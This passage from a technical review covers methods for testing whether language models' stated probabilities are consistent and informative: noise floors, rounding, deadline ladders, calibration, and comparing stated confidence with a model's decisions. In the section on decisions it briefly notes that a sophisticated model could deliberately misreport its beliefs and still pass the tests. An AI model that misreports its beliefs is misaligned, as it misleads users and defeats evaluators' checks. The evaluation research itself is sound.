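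*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends running each repeat in a fresh session and making sure that the provider isn't returning a stored copy of an earlier reply. It also warns that repeats are still necessary at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output as predictable as possible.

Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that lowering the temperature to remove noise can backfire. Suppose a model is about equally likely to answer 25% or 35% on every rung. At a normal temperature, its answers on each rung average about 30%. At temperature 0, it may settle on 35% for one deadline and 25% for the next, which turns random variation into a stable reversal that repeating the questions won't remove.

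Some scores allow for noise. Paleka and colleagues also offer a test that divides a reversal by the variation expected from a forecaster who estimates each probability by running 400 simulations. Under this test, a drop from 35% to 25% fails and one from 50% to 45% passes. But the researchers chose 400 to set the test's strictness, and a real model's estimates may vary much more or much less than this forecaster's.

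The *noise floor* is the apparent inconsistency that would arise from variation between repeats of the same question alone. Li and colleagues measured it in September 2026 for Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities for fixed-format questions about a text. They used 100 sentence pairs and 60 medical research questions with passages from the studies. Exactly one of three labels applied to each item, such as whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

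For each label, the researchers asked Jev whether it applied and, in a separate request, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Over 480 pairs, the sum differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, with an interval from 0.055 to 0.072.

The researchers then sent every request a second time. Write s and n for the answers to the positive and negative questions, with a subscript for the run. The noise floor is the average of

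|(s₁ − s₂) + (n₁ − n₂)| / √2.

If Jev's beliefs were coherent, any error in s + n would come from noise. Subtracting one run from the other removes whatever the two runs share and leaves the noise of both. On average, that difference is √2 times as large as the noise in a single run, so the formula divides by √2.

Jev's noise floor was 0.013, about a fifth of its error. Averaging the two runs confirms that noise was not the main cause. If the error had been pure noise, averaging would have reduced it from 0.064 to about 0.045, but it only fell to 0.063. Most of the error was in one direction, because Jev's probabilities for "yes" were too high. Its average probability that a particular label applied was 0.380, when the average over three labels has to be 1/3.

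The error also depended on how confident Jev was. It averaged 0.142 when the answer to the positive question was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 when the answer was at least 0.4 from 0.5. Forecasters who give extreme answers can therefore look more coherent, so a fair comparison between forecasters needs questions on which they give similar probabilities.

The same method works for ladders, using the change between two rungs in place of the sum. If a model's probabilities for the two rungs are 10% and 19% in one run and 13% and 18% in the next, the changes are nine and five points. They differ by four points, and dividing by √2 gives 2.8. The average of this figure over many subjects is the change to expect from noise alone.

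Repeating a question doesn't measure the effect of its wording. Li and colleagues also asked about the opposite of a label by naming the two remaining labels. The probabilities from the two versions differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as the original error of 0.064. Part of Jev's incoherence may therefore come from the wording rather than faulty logic. Paraphrasing a single rung, the control recommended earlier, gives a second noise floor that includes the effect of wording.

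To separate the effect of rewording from randomness, Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times and scored the copies as if they were paraphrases. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large inconsistencies they had found between real paraphrases.

### Rounding to multiples of five

According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand percentages such as 65% as approximate, while 52% suggests precision. Models' stated probabilities can be even coarser. When Li and colleagues asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B to write out its probabilities, its 960 answers used only eight different values, and 70% of the answers were 0.05 or 0.95.

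Rounding to the nearest 5% changes an answer by up to 2.5 points. It hardly affects the formula forecaster, whose answers become 10%, 20%, 40% and 65%, with a slope of 0.99. For an event with a 3% chance per year, the correct answers are 3%, 6%, 14% and 26%, which become 5%, 5%, 15% and 25%. The first two answers are now equal, and the slope drops to 0.82.

Rounding alone can create ties but not reversals, because the larger of two numbers never rounds to a lower value than the smaller one does. But it can magnify noise. If a model's underlying estimates are 12.6% for one deadline and 12.4% for the next, rounding to the nearest 5% turns them into 15% and 10%.

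More repeats don't help if the model rounds the same way each time. A tester can instead calculate how much error the rounding would cause in an otherwise perfect forecaster. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) does this to judge how consistently models use words for probabilities. It counts the distinct values each model produces, calculates the error that a perfectly consistent model would have with that few values, and compares this with the actual error. For a ladder, the tester can round the expected answers to the model's usual steps and recalculate the slope. In the example above, a model that only uses multiples of 5% should get a slope of about 0.82, so that score would not count against it.

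### How many subjects and repeats

A tester usually wants the average slope over many subjects, such as cities at risk of earthquakes. More repeats reduce the noise in each city's slope, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having picked these cities rather than others. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models. Adapted to one model's average slope, it becomes

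number of subjects = 7.85 × (V + N/K) / D².

V is the variance of the true slopes between subjects, N is the variance that noise adds to a slope from a single run, K is the number of repeats and D is the difference to detect. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

The next table assumes a standard deviation of 0.4 between subjects and 0.3 from noise.

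| Difference in slope | Subjects with 1 run | With 5 repeats | With unlimited repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 35 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 197 | 140 | 126 |

A tester could distinguish an average slope of 0.8 from 1 using 50 cities with one run each, which takes 200 answers on a four-rung ladder. With five runs of each question, 35 cities would be enough, but they would take 700 answers. Adding subjects therefore usually requires fewer answers than repeating questions, though at least some questions need a second run to measure the noise.

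Results on other tasks also varied less between repeats than between items. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), models passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of programming problems. For the median model, even unlimited repeats would narrow the interval around its score by only about 14%. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collected three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance was between responses rather than between repeats.

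Some models are far less steady, so a small pilot is worthwhile. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) recommends using a pilot to estimate the noise and then calculating how many repeats the full study needs. In one set of 24 models it analyses, the average of five repeats had a reliability of at least 0.80 out of 1 for 22 models. Another model scored about 0.07, so a study of that model with five repeats would have measured almost nothing but noise.

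The interval for the average slope must treat each subject as a unit. Forty cities with four rungs and five repeats give 800 answers, but these are not independent. When Miller allowed for related questions in a popular reading test, the margin of error tripled. One remedy is to resample whole groups, which the software library *evalci* (2026) can do. The tester draws 40 cities at random from the original 40, where the same city can be drawn more than once, and keeps all the answers for each city drawn. The tester does this thousands of times and computes the average slope each time. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval.

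### Splitting the variation by rung and subject

The formula forecaster passes every test so far. Li and colleagues note that their own checks have a similar gap. A system that always gives 1/3 to the statement that a label applies and 2/3 to the statement that it does not would pass all of them without reading the text.

Detecting the formula requires questions about other subjects, as it did with the two monarchs. The next example adds two countries, one with a stable government and no plans for a new constitution, and one whose military rulers have promised a new constitution without setting a date. The example also adds a rate-only forecaster, who picks a suitable hazard rate for each country but ignores the date of the referendum.

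| Forecaster | Referendum in 18 months | Stable government | Military rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 10, 19, 41, 65% | 10, 19, 41, 65% | 10, 19, 41, 65% |
| Rate-only | 5, 10, 23, 40% | 1, 2, 5, 10% | 20, 36, 67, 89% |
| Event-specific | 2, 25, 32, 35% | 1, 2, 5, 10% | 20, 36, 67, 89% |

The tester converts each answer to log(−log(1 − p)) and writes it as a sum of four parts:

converted answer = overall average + subject effect + rung effect + interaction.

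The subject effect is how far a country's average lies from the overall average, and the rung effect is how far a deadline's average lies from it. The *interaction* is what remains of each answer after subtracting the overall average and both effects, and it is large when the deadline affects some countries differently from others. Summing the squares of each effect over all the answers shows how much of the variation comes from each source.

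| Forecaster | Rung | Subject | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Rate-only | 32.9% | 67.1% | 0.0% |
| Event-specific | 35.4% | 60.2% | 4.4% |

The formula forecaster's answers vary only with the deadline. The rate-only forecaster's answers also vary by country but follow the same pattern over time in each. Only the event-specific forecaster's answers show any real interaction between country and deadline, because it places most of the first country's risk in the second year.

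The conversion turns constant hazard rates into parallel lines. Without it, the rate-only forecaster's answers rise by nine percentage points for the stable country and by 69 for the one under military rule, a difference that would look like a large interaction.

Noise can look like all three effects. If a flat forecaster's answers to these 12 questions varied at random, the average split would be about 27% for rung, 18% for subject and 55% for interaction. A tester with one run might mistake this split for detailed knowledge of each country. With repeated runs, the tester can estimate how much variation noise adds to each part and subtract it.

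The shares also depend on which subjects the tester picks. Even an excellent forecaster would show a small subject effect if the three countries were similar. The event-specific forecaster's interaction is only 4.4% partly because just one of the three countries has a scheduled vote. To test whether a model knows about timing, a tester should include several subjects with known dates in different years.

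## Telling informative answers from templated ones

The scores measure how a model's answers change, but don't identify the cause. A flat ladder could come from a model that has no information about an event, or from one that has a lot and still answers 30% by default. To find out which, the tester has to ask more questions, chosen according to the pattern in the answers.

The invented example below shows five patterns. The questions ask for the chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake near each of two cities within one, five and ten years. The annual chance is a constant 10% for City A and 1% for City B.

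| Pattern | City A (1, 5, 10 years) | City B (1, 5, 10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Same number everywhere | 30%, 30%, 30% | 30%, 30%, 30% |
| Varies with the deadline only | 10%, 41%, 65% | 10%, 41%, 65% |
| Varies with the city only | 40%, 40%, 40% | 5%, 5%, 5% |
| Compressed | 18%, 43%, 62% | 11%, 14%, 18% |
| Varies with both | 10%, 41%, 65% | 1%, 5%, 10% |

The tester compares answers for different cities at the same deadline and for different deadlines in the same city, counting only differences larger than the noise floor. If neither comparison shows a difference, the model gives the same number everywhere. If only one does, the answers depend on the city alone or the deadline alone. If both do, the tester checks the size of the changes, because changes that are much too small suggest compressed answers. With many subjects, the tester can instead split the variation in answers by rung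 and subject.

### The same number everywhere

A model that gives 30% for every city and deadline may have no relevant information. It may also be using 30% the way some people use "fifty-fifty", to mean that it doesn't know. Or it may have relevant information that its stated probabilities don't reflect.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found a clear case of lost information in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Cacioli asked the model 1,000 trivia questions and had it state its confidence in each answer as a percentage. It gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, though only 57.2% of its answers were right.

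AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The model's stated confidence scored 0.554, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Cacioli then trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether each answer was right, and the best version scored 0.837. The model's internal states therefore held much more information about whether its answers were right than its stated confidence did.

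Testers usually can't look inside a commercial model, but they can ask it for something other than a number, such as which of two cities is more likely to have a magnitude 6 earthquake within five years. They can repeat this for many pairs of cities. A model that usually picks the right city has information about earthquake risk but doesn't express it as a probability. If its picks are no better than chance, the 30% it gave probably carries no information about that risk.

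### Numbers that change with the deadline but not the subject

If every city gets 10%, 41% and 65%, the model is probably applying a fixed formula. But if it doesn't recognise the cities' names, a general hazard rate is a reasonable answer for all of them. Identical answers could also be right if the cities are more alike than the tester thinks.

The tester can check by asking the model, in a separate session, which city lies in an active earthquake zone. If the model can't answer correctly, the tester can add the facts to the original question, such as ten large earthquakes near City A in the past century and one near City B. If the two cities' ladders now differ, the model can use this information but didn't have it before. If the ladders still match, the model's probabilities don't reflect the evidence in the question.

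Asking about a made-up city also shows the model's default ladder of probabilities. If the model gives real cities the same ladder, their names did not affect the forecast.

### Numbers that change with the subject but not the deadline

If a model gives City A 40% at every deadline and City B 5% at every deadline, its answers may reflect how earthquake-prone each city is. People may judge countries in a similar way when asked about nuclear weapons. For other events, such as a referendum on a fixed date, giving the same probability at every deadline can be correct.

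The tester can separate these cases by asking about the later period alone: "If no such earthquake happens in the first five years, what is the chance of one in the next five?" A flat ladder implies the answer is zero, which is sensible if the referendum has already taken place, but not for earthquakes. If the model gives 40% again, that contradicts its ladder. Its ten-year answer evidently leaves out the risk it assigns to the later years.

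A model can also register a time horizon internally without using it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* examined a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, that had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. The model's internal activity ordered time horizons from seconds to centuries. But when the prompt set a horizon of one to five years, the model chose the ten-year payment about half the time, even though it would arrive too late.

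The model was mostly choosing whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the options at a two-year horizon, the model never kept its original choice. A tester who asks a model to compare two cities should therefore ask in both orders, since a model whose choice depends entirely on position can still average near 50%.

The sudden switch in Claude models' choices at ten years, described earlier, is weaker evidence of a template than it seems, because the larger payment arrived after exactly ten years and an abrupt change there was correct. A choice between two options also has to change abruptly at some point, while a forecast can rise gradually. The researchers still suspect the models used a simple rule rather than reasoning about time, partly because the smaller Claude models' choices at 20 and 50 years depended on the order of the options.

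### Compressed answers

Compressed answers vary with both the city and the deadline, but by too little. A simple account of how this can happen comes from Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*. They suppose that people estimate a probability by recalling past cases and counting how many included the event. For each case, there is a small probability d of misreading a yes as a no or a no as a yes. If the true share of yeses is p, the average estimate is

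p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d.

With d = 0.1, a true belief of 10% is reported as 18%, and one of 30% is reported as 34%, so a threefold difference in belief becomes less than a twofold difference in the reported numbers. A yes is as likely to be misread as a no, but when yeses are rare there are far more noes to misread, which moves the estimate up towards 50%. When yeses are more common than noes, the estimate moves down towards 50% for the same reason.

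The compressed row in the table shows the correct answers after applying this formula with d = 0.1. Its horizon slope between one and ten years is 0.69 for City A but 0.23 for City B, although the underlying beliefs have a slope of 1 for both cities. A tester who looked only at City B could easily mistake these answers for a template.

The answers still carry information, because a higher belief always produces a higher average report. Single reports vary around that average, but the variation can be small. With 100 recalled cases and d = 0.1, their standard deviation is three percentage points, while the gap between 18% and 34% is 16 points. A tester who knows d can also undo the compression by subtracting d from the average report and dividing by 1 − 2d.

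The tester can estimate d by splitting a rung into parts. Suppose the tester also asks the model behind the compressed row for the chance that City A's first earthquake comes in years six to ten. The true figure is 24%, which the formula turns into 29%. The model therefore gives 43% for the first five years, 29% for the next five and 62% for all ten. The two parts add up to 72%, which is ten points more than the whole. That excess equals d, because each part includes its own d and the whole includes only one.

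This question also distinguishes compression from sensible uncertainty about the hazard rate. A coherent forecaster who is unsure whether the government is secure or in trouble would say 21% for the first year, 38% for years two to ten and 59% for all ten years, so the first two figures would add up exactly to the third.

Noise can produce an excess, but naming the parts of an event can also raise people's estimates. If noise is the cause, each additional part should add another d to the total, and the probabilities of an event and its opposite should still sum to 100% on average. The commercial model Jev would fail the second check because its probabilities for "yes" were generally too high.

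Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in two models from OpenAI and two from Meta. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England, and asked separately about each event and combinations of the two. They added and subtracted the answers in eight ways that would each give zero if the probabilities were coherent. Under the noise account, the result should be near zero with equal numbers of plus and minus terms, off by d with one extra plus term, and off by 2d with two. The models' errors resembled this pattern, as people's do, and the larger models made smaller errors.

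Zhu and Griffiths prefer a different explanation, in which the forecaster combines evidence with a prior expectation. If the forecaster draws N mental samples and adds b imaginary yeses and b imaginary noes, the average report for a true belief p is (Np + b)/(N + 2b). With eight samples and one imaginary case of each kind, this is 0.8p + 0.1, the same as the formula for d = 0.1. The tester therefore can't use average reports to tell the two explanations apart, but can recover the underlying belief under either one.

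The pattern can't rule out a template either. Zhu and Griffiths point out that constant answers of 50% produce similar errors. In the noise formula, d = 0.5 removes p, so every answer is 50%. A model that always gives 30% will also seem to fit, because its answers for two parts add up to 60%, which is 30 points more than its answer for the whole and suggests d = 0.3. But at d = 0.3, beliefs of 10% and 40% should produce answers of 34% and 46%, and this model gives 30% for both. So the tester needs to check that the value of d from the sums also explains how much the answers vary between questions.

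The four models in that study are now old. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on a related rule of probability and separated lasting errors from the effects of rewording. Two were coherent to within about two percentage points on average. Three had lasting errors that differed from item to item, so a single correction may not fix their answers.

Evidence from real forecasts is mixed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that pushing its forecasts away from 50% significantly improved their Brier scores, with the largest gains for forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. Gains on both sides of 50% suggest that the answers were informative but compressed toward 50%. A forecaster that always said 30% could also gain from a lower number if events were rare, but it would have no high forecasts to improve. Averaging several forecasts may have caused some of the compression, because when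 forecasts disagree, their average is usually closer to 50% than the most confident one.

By contrast, *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) found that stated forecasts were overconfident, so pushing them further from 50% would probably make them worse. A learned correction reduced Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125. Testers should therefore measure compression for each model and each way of asking, rather than assume it.

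### Answers that vary with both, and what stated confidence is worth

Even if the answers vary with both the city and the deadline by about the right amount, the ladders alone can't show whether the differences between cities predict anything.

Trivia questions are a partial substitute, because a tester can check immediately whether higher confidence goes with correct answers. They show whether a model can turn the information it has into a useful probability, but not whether it has any information about future events.

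Cacioli's Gemma results are one reason for doubt, and Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) give another in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They asked each of five small Qwen2.5 models 3,000 factual and mathematical questions and measured confidence in three ways: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and passing earned none.

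If all three formats measured the same confidence, their results should have been closely correlated. The rank correlation was 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and choices, and 0.247 between labels and choices. One reason the numbers correlated weakly with the other formats is that 13,121 of the 15,000 were 90 or higher, which left little variation. But even after giving such a number, the models passed 26.8% of the time. Under these rules, answering is better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that acted on a confidence of 90% would never pass.

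Ghosh and colleagues converted the labels to probabilities and recalibrated them. The resulting probabilities had a low calibration error on 842 questions, mainly because they stayed near the overall success rate of 28%, as a base-rate forecaster's would. Their Brier score was 0.171, better than the score of about 0.202 from always answering 28%, so the labels did carry some information. Agreement among ten repeated answers scored better still, at 0.147, despite its worse calibration.

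Larger and newer models do much better. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 questions from TriviaQA, which Cacioli also used. On the 99 questions they kept, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. Language models therefore do not all state near-maximum confidence regardless of the answer. The exact scores are uncertain because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude only eight.

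In the same study, Meyer and colleagues asked again for confidence in the same answers, using equivalent prompts worded differently, and the numbers changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Repeating the questions didn't expose every mistake either, since for four of DeepSeek's nine errors, three further attempts all gave the same wrong answer.

### Comparing stated probabilities with choices

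A tester can also check whether a stated probability matches the model's choices. A model might say 30% for every city but recommend stronger buildings only in active earthquake zones. Its recommendations would then contain information that its answers to the ladder did not.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed two tests of this kind in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Researchers give a model a case and ask for a probability in one session and a decision in another. They don't need to know how the model weighs different kinds of mistakes, as long as its preferences stay the same from case to case.

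One test checks whether the stated probability contains all the relevant information the model used to decide. Suppose a model gives many patients a 20% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only some of them. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the others, its decisions contain information that the 20% left out. The other test checks whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. A model that diagnoses a larger share of patients at 20% than at 60% would fail.

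Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on four medical tasks with DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information about the patient that the stated probability didn't, though usually only a little. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and 15% for Llama. Decisions clearly moved in a consistent direction in nine combinations and clearly broke the rule in one.

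A ladder about the future allows only the test of direction, because the test for missing information requires known outcomes. Passing both tests doesn't prove that a model believes the probability it states. Yamin and colleagues say that a sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass. Models that did well on these tests also didn't necessarily do well on a separate test of coherence, which checks whether their probabilities fit together.

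In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how much of a model's behaviour a single degree of belief can explain. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked a model for a probability, two rougher judgements and 13 yes-or-no decisions. They inferred the degree of belief from some of these 16 responses and used it to predict the others.

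In the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other available responses, but in weak models it had much less. This is the strongest evidence that a capable model's stated number is connected to its other responses. But the study tested how well the number predicted the model's own responses rather than the truth, and it didn't vary the deadline.

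Smolin and Wilder's bets could be adapted for ladders. The bets gain 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the event happens and lose one point if it doesn't, so they are worth taking when the probability is above 33%, 20%, 10% and 5% respectively. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability for both one year and ten years. For one year, it accepts only the bets that gain 9 or 19 points, which implies a probability between 10% and 20%. For ten years, it accepts all four, which implies a probability above 33%. The deadline affects its choices even though its stated probability doesn't change.

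The tester should offer the same kind of bet at every deadline, because the wording of a decision can change the result. Smolin and Wilder described equivalent decisions as bets, as probability thresholds and as penalties for different errors. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before accepting a bet, but the strongest models mostly treated the three versions alike.

A probability and a choice from separate sessions can also disagree just because the model happened to reason differently in each. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on the reasoning that preceded them.

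A model's stated confidence can match its choices without being evidence of knowledge. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to answer questions and state their confidence. Later, each model chose whether to show its answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average AUROC gap of 0.16.

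A gap could arise even if confidence measured only the chance of being right, because a model that used a confidence cut-off would make decisions that closely matched its confidence. To check, Kumaran removed the part of four models' stated confidence that could be predicted from the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). So a ladder might match a model's choices at every deadline because both reflect the same habit.

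### How training changes which numbers a model uses

Some templates may come from the way developers train models to state probabilities. After finding that Gemma's confidence was nearly always high, Cacioli trained it on confidence levels taken from its own answers. The target was 95% if Gemma answered a question correctly in all ten attempts, 5% if it failed every time, and somewhere in between for mixed results. But 84.6% of the questions were at one of the two extremes.

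The first attempt used only questions that the model usually got right, so nearly all the targets were high. The model's AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Training on all the questions raised it to 0.774, but the model then gave almost every answer a confidence of 5% or 95%. Of the answers at 5%, 22% were right, compared with 77% of those at 95%. These confidences were informative, but a ladder from such a model could show only a jump or no change.

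Developers can also reward a model for how well its forecasts match outcomes. They usually use a *proper scoring rule*, a score on which a forecaster expects to do best by stating its actual belief. Examples include the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

The Brier and logarithmic scores both reward accurate reporting, but they penalise errors differently across the scale. Under the Brier score, reporting 5% when you believe 1% adds the same expected penalty as reporting 54% when you believe 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds almost eight times as much as the second. A model trained on the Brier score therefore has less reason to distinguish 1% from 5%, which could flatten its ladders for rare events.

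*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five proper scoring rules by training five copies of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B model on the same 7,076 news questions. Two of the rules came from a family that lets the designer choose where errors matter most. One emphasised low probabilities, and the other emphasised probabilities near 50%. The table shows results for four of the rules on 965 new questions.

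| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Emphasis on low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Emphasis near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original did, and all had better (lower) Brier scores. Turtel and colleagues estimated how much of each improvement came from removing a general bias, from more information about the events, and from less noise. For the model trained on the Brier score, removing bias reduced the original model's score by 5.8%, better information by 3.7% and lower noise by 0.4%. For the model trained on the logarithmic reward, the figures were 6.1%, 1.3% and 2.6%. When the researchers trained three copies with each of these two rewards,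 the average AUROCs were equal, but the Brier-trained models still had more information and the log-trained models less noise.

Less noise should mean fewer reversed pairs on a ladder, and more information should help separate likely events from unlikely ones. But the study didn't ask about the same event with different deadlines, so these are only predictions about ladders.

Removing bias accounted for a large share of the improvement, which is a reason for caution. Only 27% of the training questions resolved yes, so a model could improve just by lowering its probabilities in general. If it went from always saying 45% to always saying 27%, its Brier score on such questions would improve from about 0.230 to 0.197, though every ladder would remain flat.

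## What tests of language models have found

Most published tests of language models' forecasts check whether the answers are in the right order, and few measure how much the answers change. Only comparing the answers with outcomes can show whether they reflect knowledge of the event.

### Predictions for five years from 2025 to 2040

An early test came close to using ladders. In 2023 Fluri and colleagues wrote 50 questions and asked each one for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. Some were about sports records, such as the men's 100 metres. Others were about running totals, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest or the number of new medicines approved in the United States. Each of these quantities can move in only one direction, because a total never shrinks and the 100-metre record never gets slower.

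The researchers asked the questions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They ran each question several times and kept the median prediction to reduce random variation. They used the rank-correlation score described earlier to rate the order of the five predictions from 0 (perfect) to 1 (fully reversed), and counted any score above 0.2 as a strong violation. GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 42% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16%.

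The figures of 42% and 16% leave out smaller mistakes, because a set of five predictions has to be badly out of order to score above 0.2. Swapping the predictions for two neighbouring years gives a score of only 0.05, and swapping those for the first and third years gives exactly 0.2, which still doesn't count. A model would score 0.3 if it predicted that 7,500 people will have climbed Everest by 2025, then 8,500, 10,000 and 11,500 by the next three dates, but only 8,000 by 2040.

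These questions asked for quantities rather than probabilities, which made the order of the answers unusually easy to get right. A model could pass by adding a fixed number of climbers each year. Its predictions also wouldn't show its uncertainty, since a reader can't tell from a prediction of 10,000 climbers by 2032 what probability the model would give to 12,000. The study did not measure whether the predictions changed by a sensible amount, and the outcomes for all five years were still in the future.

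Fluri and colleagues found a similar error in legal decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, each described by a short criminal record, and decided again after the researchers made the record better or worse. For 78 suspects, or 5%, it refused bail on the original record but granted it on the worse one. The researchers suggest that contradictions were rarer here because the model had only a few facts and could apply a simple rule. As with a fixed formula for deadlines, such a rule can give consistent answers even if they are wrong.

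They also tried to make the models more consistent by telling them to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. GPT-4's rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on 175 pairs of opposite questions, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on 104 sets of paraphrases. The rise is only five sets and could be chance, but there is no sign that reducing one kind of contradiction reduced the other.

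### Ten checks, with outcomes to compare

Paleka and colleagues asked language models for probabilities and knew the outcomes of many of their questions. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and had language models write another 1,000 from news articles. All of these questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended.

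News articles mostly report things that happened, so questions based on them tend to resolve yes. To offset this, the researchers had a model replace some details. For example, a question about whether Tesla would complete a software upgrade in China became one about Ford in the United States.

OpenAI's model GPT-4o then turned these questions into linked sets, one kind for each of the ten checks. Some checks need two or three questions about different events, and choosing these at random might combine unrelated ones, such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. To avoid this, a model rated 2,000 possible combinations by how relevant the events were to each other, and the researchers kept the 200 highest-rated for each check. Most forecasters answered 500 sets per check.

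Only the implication check applies monotonicity to nested questions. GPT-4o could create a nested pair by loosening a threshold or by naming any other consequence of the first event, so the results don't show how models handle deadlines or thresholds in particular.

OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, failed the implication check on 27% of the pairs from forecasting sites and 18% of those from news articles. Near 50%, a reversal had to be at least about ten percentage points to count as a failure. The model failed the paraphrase check more often, on 56% and 53% of pairs respectively.

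The researchers then compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means forecasters with larger violations tended to be less accurate. The last row gives the correlation between Brier scores and errors on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Measure | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
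| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Event and its opposite sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of two conditional probabilities | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The implication check predicted accuracy less well than the exam did, and the conditional check predicted it much better.

### Why the implication check is a weak guide

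One likely reason is that flat answers pass the implication check but usually fail the conditional one, as the constant 50% did earlier. Answers with large errors can also pass the implication check. If the correct answers are 10% for the narrower event and 60% for the wider one, a forecaster who says 45% and 50% still passes. The conditional check requires one answer to equal the product of two others exactly, so an error in any of the three will usually cause a failure.

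The study's results for two models suggest that flat answers matter. The next table compares o1-mini with GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, on the news questions. P and Q are events, "both" means that both happen, and "either" means that at least one does.

| Check | A constant 50% | GPT-4o-mini failures | o1-mini failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | Passes | 10% | 18% |
| Two wordings get the same answer | Passes | 27% | 53% |
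| Event and its opposite sum to 1 | Passes | 43% | 52% |
| "Both" lies within its logical limits | Passes | 20% | 23% |
| "Either" lies within its logical limits | Passes | 13% | 48% |
| P plus Q equals "both" plus "either" | Passes | 38% | 57% |
| P equals its weighted average over Q and not-Q | Passes | 27% | 45% |
| "Either" equals P plus "Q without P" | Fails | 75% | 63% |
| Conditional probability | Fails | 88% | 66% |
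| Chain of two conditional probabilities | Fails | 85% | 54% |

GPT-4o-mini did better than o1-mini on all seven checks that a constant answer of 50% passes, and worse on all three that a constant 50% fails. A model whose answers to related questions stayed too close together would produce this pattern. Another possible explanation is that o1-mini reasons afresh about each question, which may make its answers less consistent from one question to the next but help it with conditional probabilities. Comparing how widely the two models' answers vary would help to decide between these explanations.

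Flat answers can't explain all the correlations either. Answering 50% to every question passes the check on the limits of "both", yet violations of that check had correlations of 0.68 and 0.54 with Brier scores. Constant 50% answers do fail the check that "either" equals P plus "Q without P", but violations of it had a correlation of only 0.20 with Brier scores on the forecasting-site questions.

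The implication check tested whether the probabilities were in the right order, and the known outcomes gave separate evidence of knowledge. The study did not test how sensitive the probabilities were to deadlines or thresholds. Paleka and colleagues mention checks on ordered sequences as a possible extension and note their connection to scope insensitivity.

### Six nested events at a time

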